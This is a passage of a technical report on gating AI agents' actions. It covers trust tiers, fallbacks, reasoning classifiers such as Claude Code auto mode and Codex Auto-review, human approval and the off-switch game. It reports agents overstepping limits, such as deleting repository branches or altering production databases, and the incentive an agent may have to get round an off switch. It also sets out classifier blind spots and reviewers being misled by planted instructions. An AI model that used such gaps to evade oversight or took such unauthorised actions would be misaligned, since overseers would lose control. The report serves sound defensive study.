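Every agent starts in the lowest tier. To move up, its score must stay at least 5 points above the next tier's lower limit for the whole window, but it moves down as soon as its score falls to its current tier's lower limit. A gateway outside the agent's process enforces the tier and hides forbidden tools. If the agent's safety rating falls too low, the system narrows its permissions and restores the last stable version of the agent. This combines a restricted mode with a degraded one.

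AWS requires a minimum safety score separate from the overall trust score. This is necessary because safety makes up only 20% of the trust score. Without the minimum, an agent with perfect marks for everything else and zero for safety would score 80, enough to execute and modify without approval.

The other weakness is that 50 actions are too few to provide much evidence about rare events. If none of the 50 fails, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's study of agent use suggested, about two-thirds of such windows would contain no irreversible actions. The coding agent could therefore reach the top tier through file reads and small edits, and its first database deletion would only be audited afterwards. AWS has published the pattern without test results. A trust score is reasonable evidence for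 widening access to actions the agent has already performed many times, but the gate should still score irreversible actions individually.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, but it struck her and came to a stop. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began a standard response of pulling over out of traffic. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would remain stopped after this kind of crash.

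Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but here it was safe only if nobody was under the car or in its way. In Simplex terms, the taxi was outside the set of states from which this fallback could keep people safe, and the software selected it because its information about the state was wrong. One accident can't show whether automatic pull-overs do more harm than good overall, but this one shows that an operator can't call a fallback "safe" without specifying the states from which it is safe.

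Staying still isn't safe everywhere either, for example on a railway crossing. A system may therefore need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing among them. When it doesn't know which state it is in, it can follow the principle that SAGE uses when every response is too risky, and take the one whose worst outcome is least bad. For a car that has just hit something it can't identify, that is usually to stay still. (It could also ask a remote person, as Waymo's cars sometimes do, which the section on human approval covers.)

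The coding agent's fallback could fail in much the same way. Suppose the clean-up script takes the database's address from the same settings file as the agent. If the file points to production, the gate stops the agent's delete command and then runs a script that deletes the same records. Eslamimehr gives a bound for detectors that share a weakness, and it applies equally to a controller and its fallback. If a common cause occurs with probability at most $\gamma$, and otherwise the two fail independently with probabilities of at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, then

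$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2.$$

If the agent fails 10% of the time, the script fails 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most 0.1% of the time. If they share a settings file that has a 2% chance of being wrong, that upper limit rises to about 2.1%, and further testing of the script can hardly lower it. Giving the script a fixed server identity and a password that works nowhere else can lower it, because the script then no longer depends on the shared file.

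A fault can also change the system that the fallback was designed for. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses physical failures, such as damage that changes how an aircraft responds. It adds a monitor that can trigger the switch to the fallback when the system no longer behaves as expected, and a fallback that tolerates some of these changes. In software, an agent might already have renamed half of a database's tables when the gate takes over. A fallback script tested only on an intact database may then fail or delete the wrong rows.

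An operator should therefore test a fallback from the states in which the gate will trigger it, including half-finished changes, missing information and a wrong settings file. For the clean-up, the operator could interrupt the agent after each of its usual steps, start the fallback, and check which records remain and whether the website is back online. If the agent has put the site into maintenance mode, read-only access would leave it offline, so the restricted agent also needs permission to bring the site back up.

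## Slower reasoning before acting

In slow review, a proposed action waits while a model reasons about it at greater length. This does not change the agent's permissions. If the model approves a delete command, for example, the command runs exactly as the agent proposed it.

### Who does the reasoning

The acting model can reconsider its own action, or a second model can examine it. Self-review is easy to add, but whatever misled the acting model is still in its context. An agent that wrongly assumed an address belonged to a test copy will probably make the same assumption again, and text planted by an attacker can still mislead it. Self-review also isn't an execution gate unless software outside the model controls whether the action runs.

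A second model reviewing the agent's action can be given different information and a narrower task. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, add that optimising an agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A separate reviewer isn't under that pressure, although it may share some of the agent's blind spots if the same company trained both.

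Reasoning can't supply a missing fact in either design, so the reviewer must be able to look up the server or treat the unknown address as a reason to stop.

### Fast answers and slow ones

Reasoning at length about every action would be slow and use a lot of compute, so designers usually let a fast process handle the clear cases and a slower one help with the rest. Psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a similar account of human thought, in which quick intuition handles most decisions and deliberate reasoning takes over the hard ones. Booch, Rossi and colleagues applied the idea to software in 2021 with SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI".

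Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, describe how SOFAI chooses between the two. A fast solver always answers first and reports its confidence. A controlling module accepts that answer if the confidence is high enough for the stakes, or if there isn't enough time or memory to do more. Otherwise, it uses past results to estimate what the slow solver would achieve, and calls it only if

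$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}_{\text{slow}}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}_{\text{fast}}] > \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}_{\text{slow}}].$$

A gate can use the same comparison, but when time runs out it should keep holding the delete command rather than accept the fast answer by default, as SOFAI does. If the fast answer is the agent's proposed action, accepting it by default means the command runs whenever the reviewer is too busy.

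Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues don't assume that the slow solver is always better. Suppose that the fast stage is wrong about a share $e$ of the cases it passes on. The slow stage corrects a share $r$ of those errors, but also overturns a share $s$ of the correct decisions. If each corrected error saves $\ell_1$, each new error costs $\ell_2$ and the wait costs $w$, slow review is worthwhile when

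$$e\,r\,\ell_1 > (1-e)\,s\,\ell_2 + w.$$

If 1% of the fast decisions are wrong and the slow stage corrects 80% of them, the slow stage does more harm than good once it overturns more than 0.8% of the correct decisions. This assumes that all errors are equally bad and that delay does no harm. If the fast stage sends only doubtful cases for review, and 20% of those are wrong, the limit rises to 20%. Choosing the right cases for review can therefore matter as much as the quality of the reasoning.

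The acceptable delay depends on the system. A delay of a few seconds rarely matters in a database clean-up, but the delivery robot described earlier would hit the wall before a two-second review finished.

A later experiment suggests trying checks that need less computation before long reasoning. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had a small language model colour graphs and repair faulty programs. After each attempt, a checker gave the model feedback on its errors, and a reasoning model took over only if the small model stopped improving or ran out of attempts. With up to 15 attempts, the small model solved more problems of both kinds than a reasoning model of similar size working alone. However, both tasks have an exact test of success, whereas no program can determine exactly whether a deletion is harmful,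 though one can check the database's name.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. Users who tired of the questions could turn off all the checks. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a gate, meant mainly for those users, in which a model decides in the user's place. Anthropic had logged incidents in which one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and others tried to change a production database.

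Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode runs tools on a fixed allowlist without a check because they can't change the system's state, such as file reading and search. It also runs specific commands the user has allowed, but it suspends broad user rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. The agent can also edit files inside the project without a check, since the user can review those edits through version control.

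Everything else goes to a classifier that runs on Sonnet 4.6. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, so the delete command would go there too. The classifier first acts as a fast filter, with instructions to err towards blocking, and outputs a single "yes" or "no" on whether to block the action. If the output is "no", the action runs. If it is "yes", the same model processes the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully, and makes the final decision. Because only the last instruction differs, the system can reuse almost all the computation from the first pass.

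The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage or a search for usable passwords. Users can change these rules, add exceptions and list the systems they trust. The classifier has to judge an action's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier must consider the script's contents. It also has to treat anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

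Auto mode shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action with a claim such as "the user implicitly agreed to this". It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. A separate scanner checks those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

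In Anthropic's tests of other combinations, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest false negatives, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Hiding tool results from the classifier can prevent it from seeing which server the delete command targets. If the agent looks up the server's name and gets "production", the classifier sees the lookup but not the result. If the command takes its address from a settings file that the agent read but didn't write, the classifier can't see the address either. It can still block the command because the target is uncertain, but it can't tell whether the command is safe or disastrous.

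When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. This makes auto mode a retry gate. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if there is no user interface.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

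| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | False negatives, 52 overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage makes auto mode more permissive because it examines only actions that the fast filter has flagged. It can release an action that the filter would have blocked, but it cannot stop one that the filter has let through. Adding it can therefore only reduce false positives and increase false negatives. Sending the actions that passed the filter to a reasoning model instead, and letting either stage block them, would have the opposite effect.

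Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful, which is an invented rate. Of 10,000 actions, 10 are then harmful, and the reasoning stage releases about one harmful action and 809 harmless ones that the filter had caught. Leaving aside the cost of the reasoning itself, this exchange is worthwhile if letting a harmful action run is less than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. With the earlier values of \$100,000 for the production data and \$200 for the clean-up, the ratio is 500, so the reasoning stage is worth having.

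That calculation may overstate the cost of a false positive. In auto mode the agent can usually find another way to finish the task, so a needless block might cost \$2 rather than \$200. The ratio would then be 50,000, and the fast filter alone would be the better gate. But at a false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would accumulate 20 denials after about 235 harmless actions and have to stop for the user, who might then turn the gate off. OpenAI made a similar choice with a model that reviews code, accepting somewhat fewer detections in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a defence that raises too many.

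In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but allowed the action because something in the session resembled permission. It didn't check whether that permission covered the action's full effects. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the repository's history. The delete command could lead to the same mistake, because "clear old test records" authorises a deletion, but only of test records. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

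The 17% probably represents 9 of the 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it had tuned the fast filter on the same set of overeager actions.

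Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that the company has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code. She also says that the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did, a comparison that the section on human approval examines. At Gusto, a software company and one of the customers she interviewed, about 10% of sessions included a denial. Some engineers still don't leave the riskiest actions to the classifier. One at Gusto checks every tool call himself when he works on production systems, and engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, including recursive deletes.

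### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a comparable mode for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. It examines only actions that need permission to go beyond Codex's sandbox. The reviewer is a separate agent running GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Unlike auto mode, Auto-review has no fast filter before the reviewer, so the sandbox's boundary determines which actions get slow review.

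Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer and would otherwise have interrupted somebody. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

These numbers show how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approvals were right. OpenAI relied mostly on synthetic tests to assess that. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions. The 99.3% figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and tampering with data, although they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. The 90.2% figure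 is more relevant to a developer worried about the delete command.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the two products because OpenAI's overeager actions were synthetic, Anthropic's came from real sessions, and each company decided for itself what counted as harmful.

The designs differ most clearly in what the reviewer can see. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. If the agent has looked up the server's name, this reviewer can therefore see the result, and if not, it could in principle look up the name itself. But it also reads anything an attacker has planted in the tool results and any argument the agent makes for its own actions.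 OpenAI's red-teaming found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

When Auto-review denies an action, it gives the agent its reasons. It interrupts the agent's turn after 3 consecutive denials, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one retry of exactly the same action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still deny it. If a review times out, the agent is told so, and told that a timeout is not evidence that the action is unsafe.

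### Routing conversations to reasoning models

Providers have also used slower reasoning for sensitive conversations, where the "action" is a reply to a person. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes GPT-5 as combining a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the router would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. OpenAI chose reasoning models for these conversations because its tests had found them better at following safety guidelines and resisting manipulation.

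Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router worked message by message and that each switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users could find out which model was answering only by asking it.

OpenAI soon stopped routing such conversations to the reasoning model. On 3 October 2025, its *Model release notes* announced that a retrained version of the fast model now handled them just as well, and that the router would use it to give people faster answers. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the updated model behaved as desired in 92% of a set of difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. OpenAI scored these conversations automatically and didn't publish the reasoning model's result on the same set.

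Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe a similar shift in people, who can learn to do quickly what once took deliberate effort, such as reading. This suggests that a gate could use the slow stage's decisions to train the fast one, at least for common kinds of action. The fast stage would also learn the slow stage's mistakes, so someone would have to correct those mistakes before the training.

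As with rerouted cybersecurity requests, a false positive here does little harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would make about 100 false flags for every correct one. That may be acceptable if a false flag only means waiting a little longer for an answer.

### Correcting the agent's reasoning

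The gates described so far examine an action after the agent has chosen it. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, intervene earlier, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent typically writes a short thought before each action. MirrorGuard, a model with seven billion parameters, reads this thought along with the screenshot and the history, and rewrites it if it looks unsafe. The agent then chooses its action from the corrected version:

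$$th' = \mathcal{R}(th, o, h), \qquad a' \sim \pi(th'),$$

where $th$ is the original thought, $o$ the current screen, $h$ the history, $\mathcal{R}$ the corrector and $\pi$ the agent. If the coding agent's thought was "delete the old rows at this address", the corrected one might be "first check which database this address leads to". The agent would then have a chance to find the missing fact and finish the job.

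Zhang and colleagues trained the corrector in a text-only simulation of a computer, where dangerous actions could do no damage. The training data had 14,849 examples of unsafe thoughts with corrections and 9,534 safe examples, so that the model would also learn when to leave a thought alone. They then tested it with six agents on OS-Harm, the desktop benchmark used for SafePred, and on 11 of the 13 risk categories in RiOSWorld, which includes deceptive pop-ups and risky file operations. The results for one agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS, were:

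| Guard | Unsafe on OS-Harm | Unsafe on RiOSWorld | Harmless tasks wrongly refused, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.5% | – |
| GuardAgent (blocks actions) | 16.4% | 53.9% | 8 |
| Think Twice (corrects thoughts) | 33.6% | 50.6% | 33 |
| Large model prompted to correct thoughts | 10.9% | 48.4% | 1 |
| MirrorGuard | 1.8% | 13.0% | 2 |

Across all six agents, MirrorGuard wrongly refused 5.1% of the harmless tasks, compared with 22.2% for GuardAgent. An agent may still fail a task that the guard allows, but Zhang and colleagues didn't use completed tasks as their measure because the agents completed so few even without a guard. How much the guards interfere with useful work therefore remains largely unknown.

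An extra round of reasoning doesn't explain MirrorGuard's success. The large model in the table had about ten times as many parameters and received the same instructions, but it lacked the special training and left UI-TARS unsafe in almost half of the RiOSWorld cases. Think Twice, which was trained on text-based tools, worked badly with screens and added more errors than it corrected. It refused 62% of harmless tasks on average, and on OS-Harm it made three of the six agents less safe than they were with no guard.

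MirrorGuard also leaves the final choice with the agent, which can write that it will check the address but then delete the rows anyway. An operator could run MirrorGuard before an execution gate so that fewer bad proposals reach the gate.

### When longer reasoning makes a gate worse

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning improves safety classifiers. They compared models that labelled a text as safe or unsafe at once with models that wrote out their reasoning first. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, the share of all texts labelled correctly. But when the researchers set the threshold to flag at most 1% of safe texts, models that reasoned caught a smaller share of unsafe texts. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained for this task, the share of unsafe texts caught fell from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it.

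The reasoning model was more accurate, but it also raised many false alarms. At its ordinary threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. A gate that flagged that many harmless actions would be hard to use in practice. Raising the threshold didn't help much, because reasoning had pushed nearly all the scores close to 0 or 1, and no threshold can separate a mistaken score from a correct one that is equally extreme. In one example, the model first gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned. The models that answered at once gave more moderate scores, especially when they were wrong.

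Asking a model to state its confidence in words worked even worse. On several test sets, those stated scores caught no unsafe or false texts at the 1% limit. A gate should therefore take its score from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, when those are available.

The models in these experiments were fairly small and judged texts, so the results may not apply to large models judging tool calls. Auto mode's results seem to contradict them, since its reasoning stage wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls and still caught 83% of the overeager actions. But Anthropic's table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The fast filter had instructions to err towards blocking and the reasoning stage didn't, so some of the improvement might come from the less cautious instruction. A fairer test would raise the fast filter's threshold until it also blocked only 0.4% of harmless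 calls, then compare how many harmful actions each version caught.

Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both kinds of model kept most of the advantages of each. A two-stage gate already computes both scores, so it could still use the fast one after the slow stage decides. Suppose the fast filter gives the delete command a 97% probability of harm, but the reasoning stage approves it because the developer asked for a deletion. Auto mode would run the command. A gate could instead treat such a sharp disagreement as a warning and ask the developer which database the address belongs to, though it would also ask some extra questions about harmless commands.

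## Asking a person to approve

When a gate's fast and slow stages give different results for the delete command, the gate can refer the decision to the developer, who may immediately know which database the address belongs to. Asking a person helps only if they have information the system lacks and read the question before answering.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a system designed to serve a person does better by letting that person stop it. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to the person, $U$, may be positive or negative. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it act or switch it off.

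Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets an action of value $U$ go ahead. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Suppose the delete command is worth 10 if it hits the test copy and −100 if it hits production, and there is a 5% chance that it hits production. Acting at once is worth $0.95\times10-0.05\times100$, or 4.5. A person who always decides correctly approves the good deletions and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth $0.95\times10$, or 9.5, a gain of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is because the person's answer gives the robot free information about $U$, which can't make a good decision-maker worse off.

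The gain shrinks as the person makes more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. With $\beta=10$, this person stops practically every harmful deletion but also refuses 27% of the harmless ones, and the gain falls from 5 to 2.4. With $\beta=100$, the person refuses 48% of harmless deletions and approves 27% of harmful ones. The gain is then −0.9, so the robot would do better to act without asking. The paper's own example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

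If the robot's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain has a simple form:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. If the person approves everything and the action looks good on average, both terms are zero, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

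Unlike the game, an execution gate doesn't let the system choose whether to ask. The result still matters to a gate's designer, because a system that would do better without asking has a reason to look for a way around the gate. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less incentive to leave its off switch alone if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational. Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

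The model simplifies by assuming that asking has no downside, that the robot faces a single decision, and that the person's answer is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### What approvers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to permission prompts. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

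The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, the two-stage classifier that decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Asking these testers about everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, which was below their average, so they and auto mode seem to have missed some of the same dangers.

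Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed more than 80% of the commands early in a session.

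The result is too large to be chance, but the testers were working on someone else's project in an artificial environment, where a mistake would do them no harm. Knowing about the evaluation might have made them more careful than usual, or might have led them to assume that nothing there could be dangerous. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, a week before making it the default. The published comparison omits false positives, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Overblocking is unlikely to explain the result, because auto mode's false-positive rate was 0.4% in earlier tests, but that rate comes from different data.

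The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the delete command. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the target, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because it doesn't check edits to files inside the project. That makes 89% a poor estimate for ambiguous commands, though people may also do worse on those.

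Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with its experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode. If developers tend to switch to manual approval for riskier work, manual approval will look worse than it is.

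### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its August post put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes the second figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish it, because the right rate depends on how many requests deserve refusal. If 3% do, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. If one in a thousand does, a reviewer who approves 97% refuses about thirty times as many as they should. The experiment avoids this problem by planting a command known to be dangerous, so it is much stronger evidence than the approval rate.

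Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read some of what Claude shows them. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and users often reject one simply because they want a different design.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Prompting too often may therefore lead users to turn off the prompts entirely. Few users review every action, so a comparison with a person who does would not represent most of them.

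### The queue for an answer

A careful reviewer takes time, and the wait can be much longer than the review itself. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per request on average and can therefore handle 30 an hour. In the standard single-server model, requests arrive at random and independently, review times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), and the reviewer takes requests in order. If $\lambda$ is the number of arrivals per hour and $\mu$ the number the reviewer can handle, the average time from arrival to answer, in hours, is

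$$W = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda<\mu.$$

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |
| More than 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 24 requests an hour to 29 adds about a fifth to the reviewer's work but makes the wait six times as long. The reviewer falls behind whenever several requests arrive together or one takes unusually long, and at 29 an hour has almost no idle time to catch up. At 40 requests an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour, so after three hours a new request has about 30 ahead of it and waits an hour.

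The formula gives a long-run average, and at 29 requests an hour, a queue that starts empty takes days to reach it. Agents that stop working while they wait send no further requests, so the backlog can't exceed the number of agents. Neither point helps much if a company runs hundreds of agents at once.

At 29 requests an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue cuts the average wait for a decision from 60 minutes to 2.6. Reducing the number of requests also shortens the wait considerably, and it might improve the reviewer's attention. Both calculations assume that requests arrive independently, but a single event can cause many systems to send requests at the same moment.

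### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion.

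According to the timeline Waymo (2026) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, and the cars handled them for hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections until an answer came. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops for heavy traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour as well as for dark traffic signals.

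This fits the queue model qualitatively, since the system worked for hours under a growing load and then deteriorated quickly. Waymo published neither the number of requests per hour nor the number of people answering them that night, so nobody outside the company can test the formula. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough only if the cars seldom need help at the same time. The power cut violated the model's assumption that requests arrive independently, because it led many cars to send the same request.

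The overload also affected people trying to report it. The director of the city's emergency department told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold. She also said city responders had to move many stalled cars. Waymo acknowledges two such cases in its filing.

Waymo's arrangement is weaker than human approval as this report defines it, because the car can reject the remote worker's advice. But the car does wait for an answer, and by default it stays still while waiting. That is sensible for one car at an empty junction, but many cars doing it on crowded streets can block emergency vehicles and one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that clearing such a jam could require releasing particular cars before others. Remote workers who handle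 each request separately, in order of arrival, may therefore answer them in the wrong order.

A member of the city's Board of Supervisors called for more staff, but Waymo's main technical changes instead reduce the number of requests from its cars. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and Waymo can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in that region then needn't send those requests, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One decision by a person thus replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones, but a mistake in that decision affects every car in the region.

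### What makes an approval informative

An approval is useful to the extent that it lowers the probability of harm. Suppose the delete command has a 5% chance of hitting production, and the reviewer approves every harmless command. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful commands, an approval lowers the probability only to 4.3%. If the reviewer catches 89%, an approval lowers it to 0.6%, although the log entry looks the same in both cases.

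The designer can help the approver first by asking fewer questions. Allowlists, sandboxes and classifiers can settle routine actions, which keeps questions rare enough to deserve attention. In the OpenAI figures described earlier, about 7% of actions went beyond the sandbox, and the automatic reviewer denied one in a hundred of those. If the agent asks only about the denied actions, the developer gets a few questions per 10,000 actions instead of 720.

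The question should also show the exact action and its effects. A prompt that asks "Allow this command?" shows the developer a line of code and perhaps an address from a settings file. A better prompt would state that the command will permanently delete 48,210 rows from the production server, that 1,190 of them belong to paying customers, and that the latest backup is three days old. The gate should look up these facts itself, because the agent's description may contain the mistake the developer is supposed to catch.

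Some evidence suggests that such context helps an automated reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic dangerous actions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the systems it protects, such as the state of a code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. It is unknown whether people would benefit as much, since they can ignore the extra lines as easily as the rest of the prompt.

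Finally, the gate needs a default for when nobody answers. As with slow review, a timeout shouldn't let the delete command run, partly because an attacker could then get a harmful command through by flooding the queue. Where waiting does harm, as with the halted taxis or a website left in maintenance mode, the default must put the system in a safe state, such as by pulling the taxi over or bringing the site back online. The designer should choose the default before the first request, because there may be nobody available to choose it when a request goes unanswered.

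### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers uses in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

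- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

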